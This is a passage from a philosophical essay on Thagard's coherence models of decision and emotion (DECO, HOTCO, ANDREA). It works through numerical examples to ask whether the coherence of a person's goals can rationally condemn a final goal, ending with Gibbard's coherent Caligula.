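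Schank and Ranney called this agreement acceptable, with some reason. ECHO's activations correlated with the students' own ratings at 0.56 overall, and the fit tended to be better for more experienced coders. They found no sign that any coder's results differed systematically from the rest. But they also noticed that the networks matched the students better than they matched one another. The coders also supplied a good part of each network. Of the 21 contradictions in an average network, the students had left 17 unstated, though 15 of those only recorded that the weight can't follow two paths at once.

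Goals would probably be harder to code. The students were all discussing one pendulum, and everyone could agree that its weight would follow a single path. A coder has no similar fact to use when deciding whether to set the conflict between Howard's comfort and excitement at a half or a quarter, or whether to include a link between his salary and his family.

Schank and Ranney concluded that it might be better to let people build their own networks, and they later developed Convince Me, a program for doing so. Ranney and Schank (1998), in *Toward an Integration of the Social and the Scientific*, compared people who used the program with people who did the same exercises on paper. One exercise was a two-sentence argument about abortion. People's ratings correlated with ECHO's activations at 0.81 for those using the program and 0.34 for those using paper.

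The program's users revised the structure of their arguments twice as often as they revised their ratings, while the people using paper did the reverse. Ranney and Schank interpret this as a sign of deeper reflection, and note that the program's users had the better fit even before they saw any feedback from ECHO. The pattern also shows how easily someone can keep a conclusion and change the network instead. A man who has privately decided to take the job can keep adjusting links until DECO's output matches his decision, and each adjustment may look reasonable.

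People building their own networks also have to decide which statements to label as evidence, and so which ones get priority. One of the researchers reviewed the labels from the abortion exercise without knowing who had chosen them, and questioned about 8 per cent of the statements labelled as hypotheses and 23 per cent of those labelled as evidence. One person had listed as evidence that everyone has a God-given right to live, and another that the population is too high. The questioned labels were no more common on one side of the debate than the other, and a fifth of the participants accounted for more than half of them.

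Relabelling one statement from hypothesis to evidence can reverse the result. Ranney and Schank's own network for the exercise has two conclusions, that abortion is wrong and that it is fine. Two statements count as evidence: fetuses are alive, and society kills living things all the time. A third, that it is wrong to kill things that are alive, counts as a hypothesis. The first and third statements together support "wrong", and the second supports "fine". In their run, "fine" settled at 0.47 and "wrong" at −0.29. If we relabel the third statement as evidence and keep everything else the same, with a decay of 0.04, "wrong" settles at about 0.43 and "fine" at −0.19. People would label the third statement as evidence if they find it obvious and as a hypothesis if they find it debatable.

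Deciding what counts as a value is just as hard. Ranney and Schank suggest that values and hypotheses may be the same thing in different words. "Don't act like an idiot" sounds like a value, and "bad things happen when you act like an idiot" sounds like a hypothesis, but a person could use either to make the same point. Ranney, Schank and colleagues (1994), in *I Know One When I See One*, similarly concluded that hypotheses and evidence may be closer than people generally care to admit. If so, an item's priority in a coherence model could depend on how someone happened to phrase it.

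A modeller may also leave out a priority without realising it. In one exercise that Ranney and Schank describe, Zachary wonders whether Emily would go to the cinema with him. She laughed when he fell over at baseball, but she also sent him a valentine. The text originally ended by asking whether Zachary should ask her out, and people tended to say he should, even if his chances were well below half. The network contained the evidence about Emily's feelings but nothing about how little Zachary would lose by asking. The researchers changed the question to "What do you think?"

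## Emotional coherence as a source of weights

In DECO, the modeller decides how much each final goal matters. Thagard came to think that in real people, emotions largely determine this.

DECO also cannot represent that someone cares about something. "Move" settles at 0.71 in Howard's network, which means that he accepts the move, but the figure would be the same whether he was thrilled about it or resigned to it. Thagard observes that intuitions about what to do usually involve feeling. Someone who concludes that they should take a trip to Paris, for example, is also excited about it or dreads it.

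### A second value for every element

Thagard's theory of emotional coherence therefore gives each element a *valence*, a positive or negative emotional value, in addition to its degree of acceptance. Elements can also have positive or negative emotional connections to other elements. The valence of an element depends on the valences and acceptability of all the elements connected to it.

His program HOTCO (short for "hot coherence") puts this into a network in which each unit has a valence between −1 and 1 as well as an activation. Some units, such as pleasure and pain, have an intrinsic valence, and the others acquire theirs through their links. In symbols, the valence input to unit *j* is

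*netⱼ* = Σ*ᵢ* *wᵢⱼ aᵢ vᵢ*

where *wᵢⱼ* is the weight of the link between *i* and *j*, *aᵢ* is the activation of *i*, and *vᵢ* is its valence. Valences then change by the same kind of rule as activations, with decay and with limits at −1 and 1.

Thagard's example is a person who comes to dislike the dentist because dentists cause pain. Suppose "dentist" has links of 0.1 to "causes pain" and to "healthy teeth". "Causes pain" has an activation of 0.8 and a valence of −0.9, so it contributes 0.1 × 0.8 × −0.9 = −0.072. "Healthy teeth" has an activation of 0.5 and a valence of 0.6, so it contributes 0.03. The total valence input to "dentist" is −0.042. If its valence starts at zero, it is also −0.042 after one round. If the other two units stay fixed and the decay is 0.05, it settles at −0.46.

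If the patient then learns that the dentist uses a good anaesthetic, she will still dislike pain as much as before, but she will be less confident that the visit will hurt.

| Activation of "causes pain" | Settled valence of "dentist" |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.38 |
| −0.5 | 0.60 |

The first three rows are sensible and resemble an expected-utility calculation. Thagard makes this comparison, likening acceptability to probability and valence to utility, but warns that neither has to follow the mathematical rules of its counterpart.

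The last row shows why the difference matters. A probability can't fall below zero, so in decision theory an outcome that the patient has ruled out doesn't affect the value of the visit. An activation can be negative, however, and multiplying it by a negative valence gives a positive number. The visit therefore becomes more attractive if she has considered pain and rejected it than if she had never thought of it. This might be interpreted as relief, but a modeller could also list other disasters that the visit won't cause, such as fire and bankruptcy, and each one she rejected would make the visit more attractive too.

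Thagard keeps acceptance alongside valence partly because feelings depend on beliefs and partly because the two can differ. On the first warm day after a long winter, a student may judge that finishing overdue projects fits best with graduating, but go outside anyway. HOTCO can represent this by giving the projects a higher activation and the sunshine a higher valence. DECO has only one value for each action, so it can't represent someone who does what they think is worse.

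### The patient who couldn't choose a restaurant

Thagard had linked emotion to goals before he wrote the chapter on HOTCO. In *Emotional Decisions*, Barnes and Thagard (1996) combined DECO with the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work on patients with frontal lobe damage. One patient, known as EVR, had normal or better intelligence and memory. He could list possible responses to a social situation, work out their consequences and reason about morality at an advanced level, but he could spend hours comparing restaurants' seating plans, menus and atmosphere without deciding where to eat.

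Damasio's explanation is the *somatic marker hypothesis*. When people imagine the outcome of an option, a bodily feeling normally marks it as good or bad, and they don't consider options that have no marker. These feelings come from earlier experiences of reward and punishment. On this account, EVR had lost the markers and could only analyze costs and benefits endlessly.

Barnes and Thagard attached the markers to goals instead of options. They proposed that more important goals have stronger emotional tags, which supply the priorities in DECO. Goals with no tag drop out of the calculation. In their sketch of a decision, new information clashes with a goal and causes a negative emotion, which interrupts whatever the person was doing. The person then reconsiders their goals, and their feelings determine how the goals rank. They imagine and evaluate some new options, and a coherence calculation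 selects one.

This explanation of EVR works less well in DECO than it first appears to. Barnes and Thagard suggest that EVR couldn't choose a restaurant because none of his goals, such as saving money and staying healthy, was more important than the others. But Howard's three final goals also had equal priority, and DECO still reached a decision. If saving money and staying healthy count equally, a restaurant that is both cheap and healthy should still win easily.

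The model produces indecision if EVR's goals have no priority, since every unit in DECO then stays at zero. That fits his failure to choose but doesn't explain why he kept comparing menus. If goals without tags drop out of the deliberation, he should have had no basis for comparing the restaurants.

Other details of the case suggest different explanations. Barnes and Thagard mention in a note that EVR had no trouble with hypothetical decisions, which presumably also require weighing one goal against another. The researchers who studied him found that his goals stayed stable only if someone repeatedly presented them to him, which suggests he had trouble keeping a goal in mind. The philosopher Philip Gerrans has argued that such patients can't form images of future events. Someone who couldn't picture the evening ahead might feel nothing about it, and his lack of feeling would be a result of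 the problem, not its cause.

Leaving out every goal that has no feeling attached is also risky. Many 25-year-olds feel nothing about their pensions, so on Barnes and Thagard's proposal their pensions would have no influence on their decisions. This may well describe how they behave, but it is poor advice.

### Whether valence explains a priority

Replacing a priority of 0.8 for prestige with a valence of 0.8 does not explain why Howard cares about prestige. HOTCO needs this kind of input from the modeller as much as DECO does, because without any intrinsic valences Howard would have no feelings about anything.

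Valence is more than a new name for priority, because we can look for a feeling separately from the choice it is supposed to explain. Before he decides, Howard can tell us that the thought of Harvard excites him, and if he then turns the offer down, that counts against the model. Thagard knew someone who would flip a coin between two options and notice how she felt about the result, which gave her a better idea of what she wanted.

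Damasio's hypothesis also partly explains where priorities come from. If colleagues have admired Howard whenever he won a prize, the thought of more prestige may now give him a pleasant feeling. But he could have acquired the same feeling from people whose admiration wasn't worth having.

Thagard accepts that a full theory would also need to include a way to evaluate goals. He says that people who care only about sex, drugs and rock and roll may achieve local coherence but have much to learn about what else enriches a life. They could not learn this from HOTCO, because it would start from the valences they already have.

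### Making intuition better informed

Thagard's interest in intuition came partly from teaching. Many students in his critical thinking course disliked their textbooks' method of weighting criteria and adding up the scores. He thinks they had a point. A student might carefully calculate that she should study philosophy and then find that she doesn't want to, perhaps because her numbers didn't reflect what she cares about.

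He also cites an experiment by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler on students' preferences among strawberry jams and among college courses. Students who had to analyse their reasons made choices that agreed less with expert opinion than those of less analytical students. Wilson and Schooler suggest that the analysis led students to focus on unimportant criteria. For jam, though, agreement with experts is an odd measure of success, since a student who likes a jam that experts dislike should probably buy it.

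Thagard concedes much of the textbooks' case against intuition. People may choose chocolate ice cream only because they never thought of a healthier dessert. A craving can keep them from noticing other desires that they would notice at a calmer moment. An employer's dislike of a candidate may come from prejudice, and it is hard to tell by introspection whether a gut feeling has a reliable source. Intuition also does little to settle disagreements, because nobody can expect to persuade a committee by saying that their feelings are stronger than everyone else's.

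His compromise, which he calls Informed Intuition, has four steps:

1. Set out the problem carefully, with the goals at stake and a broad range of actions that might achieve them.
2. Reflect on how much each goal matters, and look for goals that a craving or some other emotional distortion has inflated.
3. Examine the evidence for beliefs about which actions would serve which goals, and revise the beliefs that lack support.
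4. Make an intuitive judgment while monitoring the emotional reaction to each option, and ask other people whether the decision seems reasonable.

The first and third steps deal with overlooked options and false beliefs. The second is harder to follow. To tell whether a craving has inflated a goal's importance, people need some idea of how much the goal ought to matter, and under this procedure they can judge that only by their other feelings. Waiting helps with cravings, because they pass, but not with long-held prejudices.

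Thagard thinks that people notice emotional distortions in others more easily than in themselves, which is a good reason to ask for a second opinion. But colleagues who share an employer's prejudice will tell the employer that the decision is reasonable. Thagard presents the procedure as advice and does not report testing whether people who follow it make better decisions.

The philosopher Linquist raises a similar objection in his review of Thagard's book *Hot Thought*. Thagard argues that emotion influences all human decisions, so a method that makes its influence explicit is less likely to mislead us than one that ignores it. Linquist replies that emotion's being always present doesn't prove that it distorts reasoning, any more than road friction proves that a car will leave its path. And if people can't reliably identify which feelings help them, a method that relies on the wrong ones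 may be worse than one that leaves feelings out.

### When feeling affects belief

Under the three principles, acceptance influences valence but not the reverse. Believing that Paris will be fun makes someone want to go, but wanting to go doesn't influence the belief. A model with this restriction can't represent wishful thinking, which is a fault in a theory of how people actually reason.

Thagard later used a modified version of HOTCO to explain why a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder in 1995. Linquist complains that the model reached the jury's verdict only because Thagard had increased the influence of valence on judgment.

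Changing the strength of a juror's feelings in the model can reverse the verdict. Suppose the evidence gives "he is guilty" a net input of 0.03. With a decay of 0.05, the unit settles at 0.38, and the juror believes that the defendant is guilty. If the juror's affection for the defendant adds an input of −0.01, the unit settles at 0.29, and the juror still believes he is guilty. If it adds −0.05, the unit settles at −0.29, and the juror votes to acquit on the same evidence. A modeller who can set the strength of feeling after learning the verdict can reproduce either verdict. The explanation would be more convincing if the modeller measured the jurors' feelings beforehand, or chose the strength to fit one trial and used it to predict the verdict in another.

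Letting feeling affect acceptance is sometimes reasonable. Caring about something is an ordinary reason to pursue it, so Howard can adopt a goal because he cares about it without engaging in wishful thinking. It would be wishful thinking if his excitement about Harvard convinced him that his family would love it there. HOTCO puts goals and beliefs in the same network, so if the model is supposed to give good advice, a programmer who lets valence affect acceptance needs to restrict the effect to goals and actions.

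Linquist also describes cases in which belief fails to influence feeling. Someone with a snake phobia may know that a snake is harmless, is busy with something else and has never bitten anyone, and still be terrified. In HOTCO these reassuring thoughts would have positive valences, and together they could outweigh the fear and activate "remain perfectly calm". A modeller could prevent this by cutting the links between the reassuring thoughts and the feeling, but would have to know in advance which fears persist despite the evidence.

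### Models of the brain

HOTCO's units stand for ideas such as "dentist", and nothing in the program corresponds to a part of the brain. In 2004 Brandon Wagar and Thagard published GAGE, which they named after Phineas Gage, a railway worker who survived an iron rod through his skull in 1848 but afterwards made bad practical and social decisions. GAGE contains simulated neurons in regions such as the prefrontal cortex, the hippocampus and the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, and the connections between them follow the known anatomy. When Wagar and Thagard cut certain connections, the program's decisions changed roughly as patients' decisions do after the same injury.

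GAGE provides a test that HOTCO can't, because a surgeon's scan shows which connection a patient has lost. Thagard regards the two programs as descriptions of the same brain circuits at different levels of detail, with each HOTCO unit corresponding to groups of neurons in GAGE. Linquist doubts this because Thagard based HOTCO on how ideas relate and GAGE on anatomy, and there is little reason to expect ideas with related meanings to correspond to closely connected neurons.

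Litt, Eliasmith and Thagard (2008), in *Neural Affective Decision Theory*, describe a later model, ANDREA, which simulates several thousand neurons in seven brain areas. Its main equation is

*S*(*t*) = *A*(*t*) × *V*(*t*)

where *V* is a baseline valuation of something at time *t*, *A* is the person's emotional arousal, and *S* is the resulting subjective value. Arousal rises when an outcome differs from what the person expected, and it rises more for losses than for gains. Suppose that winning $100 has a baseline value of 100 and raises arousal to 1.2, while losing $100 has a baseline value of −100 and raises it to 1.8. The subjective values are then 120 and −180. In this way ANDREA accounts for loss aversion, the well-known finding that losses affect people more than equal gains.

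The model uses one system, based on the brain chemical dopamine, for outcomes that are better than expected and another, based on serotonin, for outcomes that are worse. A rise of $5,000 could therefore please Howard if he had expected nothing and disappoint him if he had expected $10,000. DECO would give the salary the same priority in both cases unless the modeller changed that priority.

ANDREA explains how surprise can change the weight of an outcome, but not why the outcome has value in the first place, because *V* is an input to the model. The equation also has no term for how an outcome fits with a person's other goals. Litt and colleagues give a more detailed account than HOTCO does of how the brain might value a salary, but they don't address whether wanting the salary makes sense alongside wanting a quiet life.

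Thagard had acknowledged that happiness, anger and fear are far more complex than a positive or negative valence, and his more recent work concerns emotions themselves. *The semantic pointer theory of emotion* (Kajić, Schröder and colleagues, 2019) presents a model, POEM, of how the brain generates emotions, including immediate reactions to some stimuli. A *semantic pointer* is a pattern of neural activity that compresses several other patterns into one. *Emotional Change* (Thagard, Larocque and Kajić, 2023) applies the theory to how psychotherapists help people feel less sad or anxious. It treats an emotion as a brain process that combines a representation of a situation, a physiological reaction to it, and an appraisal of how the situation bears on the person's goals.

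This account of emotion is much richer than HOTCO's, but it makes emotion harder to use as the source of a goal's priority. If Howard is excited about Harvard partly because he judges it would serve his wish for prestige, his excitement already depends on how much he wants prestige. The 1996 sketch has the same difficulty in its first step, where new information upsets someone because it clashes with a goal they already care about. The physiological reaction could supply some independent input, since hunger and pain don't depend on a judgment about goals. It is less obvious what bodily state could make someone care about advancing the science of decision making unless they already thought it mattered.

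## Whether coherence puts purely structural pressure on goals

Whether priorities come from the modeller or from a person's feelings, they come from outside the network. This matters for the most ambitious claim anyone could make with DECO, which is that someone can be irrational in having a certain final goal even if nobody has judged the goal itself to be bad. The argument would go like this:

1. The links record only which actions and goals help or hinder one another.
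2. Finding the division that fits best requires no judgment about which goals are worth having.
3. The division that fits best sometimes leaves out a final goal.
4. So the structure of a person's goals can be enough to condemn one of them.

If the argument works, instrumentalism is false, because we can criticize final goals on rational grounds. The criticism would also be hard to dismiss, because it wouldn't rely on anyone else's values.

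In *Fitting Things Together* (2021), the philosopher Alex Worsnip gives three marks of a structural judgment. First, we can make it knowing only what is in the person's mind, not their circumstances or evidence. Second, people who disagree deeply about what is worth doing can still agree on it. Third, it depends mostly on the pattern of someone's attitudes rather than on what the attitudes are about, so believing something and its opposite is a fault whatever the subject.

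DECO fails the first of these tests if we take the principle of judgment literally, because we would have to look at Howard's evidence to learn which of his beliefs about facilitation are reasonable. A defender can drop the principle and record whatever Howard believes. Howard could then have a perfectly coherent plan based on a delusion, but a structural theory should allow that. Daniel Fogal, in *Rational Requirements and the Primacy of Pressure*, describes a conspiracy theorist who keeps his beliefs consistent by dismissing all the evidence against them. The conspiracy theorist is much more rational structurally than substantively.

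### What the links record

Some facilitations are purely causal. Whether daily running helps someone finish a marathon does not depend on what anyone values. In other cases, the degree of facilitation includes an evaluation. If a man wants to be a good son, the modeller cannot specify how much a Sunday phone call contributes to that goal without a view about what sons owe their parents.

The best reply is that the evaluation can be the man's own. If he thinks that phoning every week is most of what a good son does, the modeller can enter 0.8 without agreeing. Someone who thinks the man owes his parents far more can still accept that phoning fits his goals as he understands them.

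This reply is harder to give about the number of goals a person has. Suppose a woman is choosing between a night job that would pay for her travels and a day job that would be better for her health. Travel and health each have a priority of 4, each job serves its goal with a weight of 4, and the jobs conflict with a weight of 6. The best division with either job scores 18. Now suppose the modeller replaces "health" with "sleep" and "fitness", each with the same priority and the same link to the day job that health had. The day job now wins by 26 to 22, although nothing about the woman has changed.

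The modeller could restore the tie by halving the weights for sleep and fitness. But that assumes she cares about them as parts of one thing rather than separately, and she may never have thought about it. If she has no view, the modeller has to decide for her.

The way the modeller words a goal can matter even more. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain as most people do, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would schedule an agonizing operation for Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. This choice looks like a mistake if the modeller gives him the goal "avoid pain", but it serves the goal "avoid pain on days other than Tuesday". The second wording describes him more accurately, so there is nothing to criticize on structural grounds, and anyone who objects that the day of the week can't matter is making a substantive judgment about pain.

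Sharon Street defends this man in her paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). A reply, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), considers a version in which his preferences change at midnight and he regrets scheduling the operation. Street points out that his earlier and later stages are then effectively at war. That looks more like incoherence, but DECO represents only the goals a person has at one time, so each stage could be coherent by its measure.

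### Whether priorities are judgments of worth

Premise 2 is true of the search, since a computer can score every division of Howard's goals without information about what they are worth. But the constraints alone give a division and its reverse the same score, so the result depends on priorities. The premise is therefore true only if priorities aren't judgments of worth.

An early statement of the theory, *Inference Plan*, says that some goals are desirable for "intrinsic or other non-coherence reasons". The word "desirable" suggests that these goals deserve to be wanted. If priority means this, somebody has to judge how much each goal deserves to be wanted before the program can run, and premise 2 is false. A defender of the structural argument should replace "desirable" with "desired". Priority would then measure how much the person wants something before considering how it fits with everything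 else.

This doesn't make the theory less structural, because what a structural demand requires of a person usually depends on their attitudes. The grocery shopper would not be at fault for not intending to get on the bike if they didn't intend to shop, although the demand has the same form for everyone. A coherence theory could likewise require everyone to maximize fit given their own priorities, with different recommendations for people whose priorities differ.

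Fogal explains how the strength of an attitude might matter. On the standard view, which he associates mainly with the philosopher John Broome, structural rationality is a set of strict rules, and breaking any of them makes a person irrational. Fogal thinks all such rules have exceptions. Suppose a woman believes that it's raining and that the match is off if it's raining, but also believes that someone has slipped her a drug that ruins her reasoning. She may not be at fault for failing to conclude that the match is off.

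Fogal therefore proposes that attitudes exert *pressure*, which, like a force, has a direction and a strength. Her two beliefs push her towards the conclusion, but other attitudes can push the other way or weaken that push. What she is structurally required to do depends on how all the pressures balance. No single source of pressure decides the matter, though one may be enough when nothing opposes it.

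DECO has much in common with this picture. Each link exerts some pressure, other links can outweigh it, and the settled activation is the net result. The main difference is that DECO has no mechanism for what Fogal calls undermining. If you come to believe that your friend is a habitual liar, this belief makes his word count for less, but it isn't evidence that what he told you is false. In DECO, one element can raise or lower another's activation, but no element can weaken a link between two others, so the modeller would have to lower the link's weight by hand.

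Fogal also suggests that the pressure from an attitude is generally proportional to the justification the attitude would provide if the person were fully justified in having it. This gives the defender a good account of priority. Howard's wish for prestige counts for as much in his network as it would deserve to count if he were right to want prestige that much, whether or not he is right.

But this defence weakens the conclusion, because the case against a goal now depends on the strength of the person's other goals as well as on structure. An instrumentalist already accepts that several strong desires can outweigh a weak one when someone decides what to pursue. The remaining dispute is whether the person should also give up the outweighed goal.

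### What it means to give up a goal

Premise 3 is true if it means only that the division with the highest score can reject a goal that has priority. For example, the students who planned to study and save had to reject fun. Whether rejecting a goal in this way is a criticism of it depends on what kind of attitude a goal is.

Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients who will die without it. She can't coherently intend to save both, because she knows she can save only one. But she can want both to live, and we would think less of her if she stopped wanting the second to live once she had decided to treat the first. Incompatibility is therefore a good reason to drop one of two goals if goals are intentions, but it may only be bad luck if they are things a person wants.

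Fogal's account gives the same result. He observes that when attitudes conflict, normally no one can be justified in holding them all at once. That is true of contradictory beliefs and of the doctor's two intentions, but she could easily be justified in wanting each patient to live. Even Oedipus might be justified in wanting to live with Jocasta, because she is good company, and in wanting not to be married to his mother, though he can't be justified in planning to do both.

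Some combinations of wants, however, seem irrational. Fogal quotes an example of Worsnip's in which a restaurant offers three dishes, each delicious in its own way. A diner could reasonably prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, or the third to the first, but it would be irrational to have all three preferences together.

The diner is also a problem for philosophers such as Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord, who try to explain incoherence as a failure to respond to reasons. On this view, as Fink describes it, structural irrationality is part of substantive irrationality. If a set of attitudes is incoherent, the person should have decisive reason not to have at least one of them. But none of the diner's preferences is wrong on its own. Fogal and Worsnip, in *Which Reasons?*, defend the opposing view that the two kinds of rationality are deeply distinct.

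The example supports the claim that structure can put pressure on what people want. But the diner could correct the fault by changing any one of the three preferences, and the structure does not determine which one to change. Fogal thinks this is common. In another of his examples, Tom believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he himself can't fly, and he is about equally confident of all three. Any two of these beliefs count against the third, so we can say only that he shouldn't hold all three together.

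A father is in a similar position if he wants to work long hours, sleep eight hours a night and spend every evening with his children, and can manage any two of these but not all three. Suppose each goal has a priority of 4. DECO's constraints hold only between pairs, so we give each pair of goals a conflict of weight 3. Giving up any one goal scores 14, keeping all three scores 12, and giving up any two scores 10. This result fits Fogal's view that the father must give something up and that the structure does not determine what.

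But when the network settles at the default settings, all three goals end up at about 0.30, so the program accepts all three, which is the one combination the father can't achieve.

The score also stops matching Fogal's view if one goal matters slightly less. Suppose the father cares a tenth less about sleep. Giving up sleep still scores 14, but giving up either of the other goals now scores 13.6, so the best division rejects sleep. Fogal accepts that the strength of an attitude affects how people should resolve a conflict, but he doesn't think that the pressures always combine into an overall verdict. He says Tom's confidence in each belief need only be *comparable* for the result to be unclear. The coherence score turns any difference in priority, however small, into a verdict, and the father could reasonably doubt that a difference of a tenth shows he ought to stop wanting sleep.

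### Which relations count as coherence

Thagard and Verbeurgt's definition leaves open what the constraints represent. They list thirteen kinds of coherence problem, each with its own elements and relations. In perception, the elements are images, and positive constraints come from how the parts connect. In law, the elements are principles and court decisions, and a principle coheres with the decisions it justifies. For practical reasoning, they choose facilitation and incompatibility as the relations and interpret accepted elements as desirable. The mathematics is the same in every case, so it can't explain why these two relations should determine which goals are desirable.

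Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) relies on a different relation. Smith thinks we can reason about what to want much as we fit moral principles to particular moral judgments. Someone with many specific desires may find a more general desire that explains and justifies them. She has a reason to add it if it makes the whole set more unified. She may also lose a specific desire that doesn't fit.

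Suppose a woman gives money to refugees, prisoners and flood victims, but refuses to help anyone from one particular town, for no reason she can name. A general desire to relieve suffering would explain all her giving but make her refusal look like an arbitrary exception, so on Smith's account the refusal makes her desires less unified. In DECO, her goals would still be coherent, because refusing to help the town doesn't hinder her other giving and even leaves more money for it. Whether her goals are coherent depends on whether we count similarity between cases as a constraint.

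If we count it, we need to say which similarities matter. Someone can enjoy sailing and chess but not golf without any general desire that explains the difference, and nobody would call this arbitrary. The woman's exception seems worse because we think people who are suffering have an equal claim to help wherever they come from. That is a substantive judgment about which differences matter, even if she shares it.

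Andrea Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, gives a similar example about belief, in which an imaginary person, Shannon, doesn't accept the usual standards for comparing scientific theories, such as simplicity and explanatory power. Guardo argues that Shannon is very peculiar but still a genuine believer, and he calls the usual standards substantive normative assumptions. DECO applies one of these standards, simplicity, when it favors plans with fewer actions. Someone who enjoys elaborate schemes could reasonably ask why his plans should score lower for having more actions.

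The best reply is that facilitation and incompatibility matter to anyone who has goals. If Howard didn't care what would help or hinder his prestige, we would doubt that prestige was one of his goals. So choosing these two relations is not just a matter of taste, the way a preference for simple plans might be.

This seems right, but it justifies only part of the model. It explains why a goal should support its means, and why two plans that can't be carried out together shouldn't both be accepted. It does not explain why having the means should support the goal, since people can give no weight to having the means and still have goals. The support that DECO passes from actions to goals, which is the main way the model goes beyond instrumentalism, therefore needs a separate defence.

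Some coherence theories openly rely on substantive values. Thagard and Verbeurgt mention Susan Hurley, who defends a coherence account of practical, ethical and legal reasoning in *Natural Reasons* (1989). For Hurley, people ought, all things considered, to do what the best theory of the relevant specific values, such as justice and kindness, would favour. They look for that theory partly by considering cases they have already settled, as a judge looks at precedents. On this view, coherence is a way to settle conflicts between values that already give people reasons. Hurley's theory can therefore be used to criticize goals, but the criticism depends on those values as well as on structure.

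### Why anyone should want coherent goals

Some philosophers doubt that coherence matters in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Structural Rationality*, Niko Kolodny rejects requirements of "formal coherence as such", including the requirement to take the means to one's ends, though he accepts that people shouldn't act against their own judgment of what they ought to do. Sceptics often ask what reason anyone has to be structurally rational. The entry replies, citing Worsnip, that it would be enough if there were always some reason to make each particular response that structural rationality requires, even if no single reason covered every case.

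Millgram and Thagard offer two reasons for seeking coherence among goals. The first is that connected goals are easier to achieve together, as in the example of the academic and her book.

This is an instrumental reason to seek coherence, as a way to get more of what we want, and an instrumentalist can accept it whenever it is true. But it doesn't show that anyone should stop wanting something. If Howard gives up his wish for comfort, he will satisfy a larger share of the wishes he has left, but he won't be any more comfortable. Judged by his original wishes, he has gained only if giving up this one helps him get something else he wanted.

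Taken further, a concern for ease would favour wanting very little. Thagard and Verbeurgt suggest measuring the coherence of a network of any size by dividing the weight of the satisfied constraints by the total weight. The best division of Howard's goals satisfies constraints weighing 73 out of a total of 81, or 90 per cent. A man who only wants a cup of tea, and who puts the kettle on, scores 100 per cent. The measure was meant to assess how well a division solves a given problem, not to rank people's lives, but the comparison shows why ease of achievement can't be the only reason for choosing goals.

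Millgram and Thagard's second reason is that a person's life has to hang together. They could mean that without some unity there would be no single person making decisions. That may be true, but almost everyone already has that much unity. Howard is plainly one person while he hesitates between Harvard and home, and would still be one if he never resolved the conflict.

They could also mean that a unified life is a better life. This is a substantive ideal that many people would accept but others could reject. A doctor who spends her weekends racing motorcycles and her holidays in a monastery may have a good life even if no one can find a theme in it. A critic quoted in *Strength And Order In Practical Reasoning* (2002) asks why practical reasoning should be only about values such as pleasure or the coherence of one's life, and not give equal weight to friendship, loyalty and justice.

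If unity is valuable, a modeller could add "have a unified life" as a goal with its own priority and weigh it against the others. It might then be outweighed, like any other goal. To use coherence as the standard for every decision, Millgram and Thagard would have to explain why we should judge all other goals by this one ideal.

They also warn that a very coherent life is fragile. For example, a violinist has three goals: good company, an income and applause. Each has a priority link of 0.02, and she achieves all three by playing in an orchestra, which has a link of 0.04 to each. The goals settle at about 0.45. A second woman has the same three goals but serves each with a separate activity, and hers settle at about 0.37. The violinist's goals get more support because they all depend on the orchestra.

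Suppose an injury stops the violinist from playing, and we fix the unit for playing at −1. All three of her goals fall to about −0.29. If the second woman loses one of her activities, only one of her goals falls to −0.29, and the other two stay at 0.37.

The violinist's loss is realistic, but the network's response to it isn't good advice. DECO rejects company as a goal because she can no longer get it by playing, but she has good reason to look for it elsewhere, and an instrumentalist would tell her to do so. The links that made her goals more acceptable while she could play now make them less acceptable.

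The warning against too much coherence among goals also makes it harder to treat coherence as a structural requirement. Nobody warns people against having beliefs that are too consistent. If people can have too much coherence among their goals, they must be able to judge how much is enough, presumably by asking how much they might lose. A defender could say that the structural pressure remains but prudence sometimes outweighs it. Then a person who keeps a few unrelated goals for safety would be making a structural mistake for a good reason, and it's hard to see what the mistake is.

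### The coherent Caligula

Philosophers who base reasons on a person's own attitudes often have to answer a case devised by Allan Gibbard, in which the emperor Caligula wants above all to torture people for fun and has no conflicting attitudes. Street, a constructivist, holds that something is a reason for a person A if the judgment that it is a reason "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons" (quoted in Guardo). She accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula would therefore have conclusive reasons to torture people. She thinks that most of us have different reasons only because we happen to share a human nature that gives us different starting points from his.

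Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, describes Street's theory as claiming to make no substantive normative assumptions while allowing that people can be wrong about what they have reason to do. The structural reading of DECO has the same aim. Caligula is a good test of this reading because we can write down his network and see what the program recommends.

Suppose torture is Caligula's only goal with priority. Staying in power facilitates torture, bribing the palace guard facilitates staying in power, and retiring to the country is incompatible with staying in power. At the default settings, torture settles at 0.55, staying in power at 0.53, bribing the guard at 0.30 and retiring at −0.39. DECO's output would therefore favor bribing the guard, staying in power and continuing to torture. This plan satisfies every constraint, scoring 18 out of 18, so Caligula is proportionally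 more coherent than Howard.

The opposite plan, in which he gives up torture and retires, scores 14. The 4-point difference comes entirely from the priority assigned to torture. Without that priority, his goals would fit together equally well under either plan, so their structure counts neither for nor against torture.

DECO could reject Caligula's goal of torture if he had other goals. Suppose he also wants to be loved by the people and to have friends, each with the same priority as torture, and torture is fully incompatible with both. Giving up torture then scores 34 and keeping it scores 30. This is the kind of criticism Millgram and Thagard have in mind, and it might persuade a real tyrant, since few people want only one thing. But Caligula could escape the criticism by caring less about love and friendship. If he cared only a quarter as much about them, keeping torture would win by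 30 to 28.

Smith hopes that everyone who reasoned fully about their desires would want the same things, so he might reply that such reasoning would lead Caligula to give up torture. But Caligula's desires are already unified. A desire for other people's welfare would not help explain or justify anything he now wants. It would increase unity only if he already cared about people to some extent, and Gibbard's description leaves that out.

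A defender of structural rationality can accept DECO's result without agreeing that Caligula ought to torture anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers keep structural requirements separate from reasons so that an immoral attitude can't give someone a reason to adopt others. On this view, Caligula would be incoherent if he intended to go on torturing people and believed that he had to bribe the guard to do so, but didn't intend to bribe him. It doesn't follow that he has any reason to bribe the guard. He could also restore coherence by giving up torture, which he has excellent reasons to do, whether or not he cares about them.

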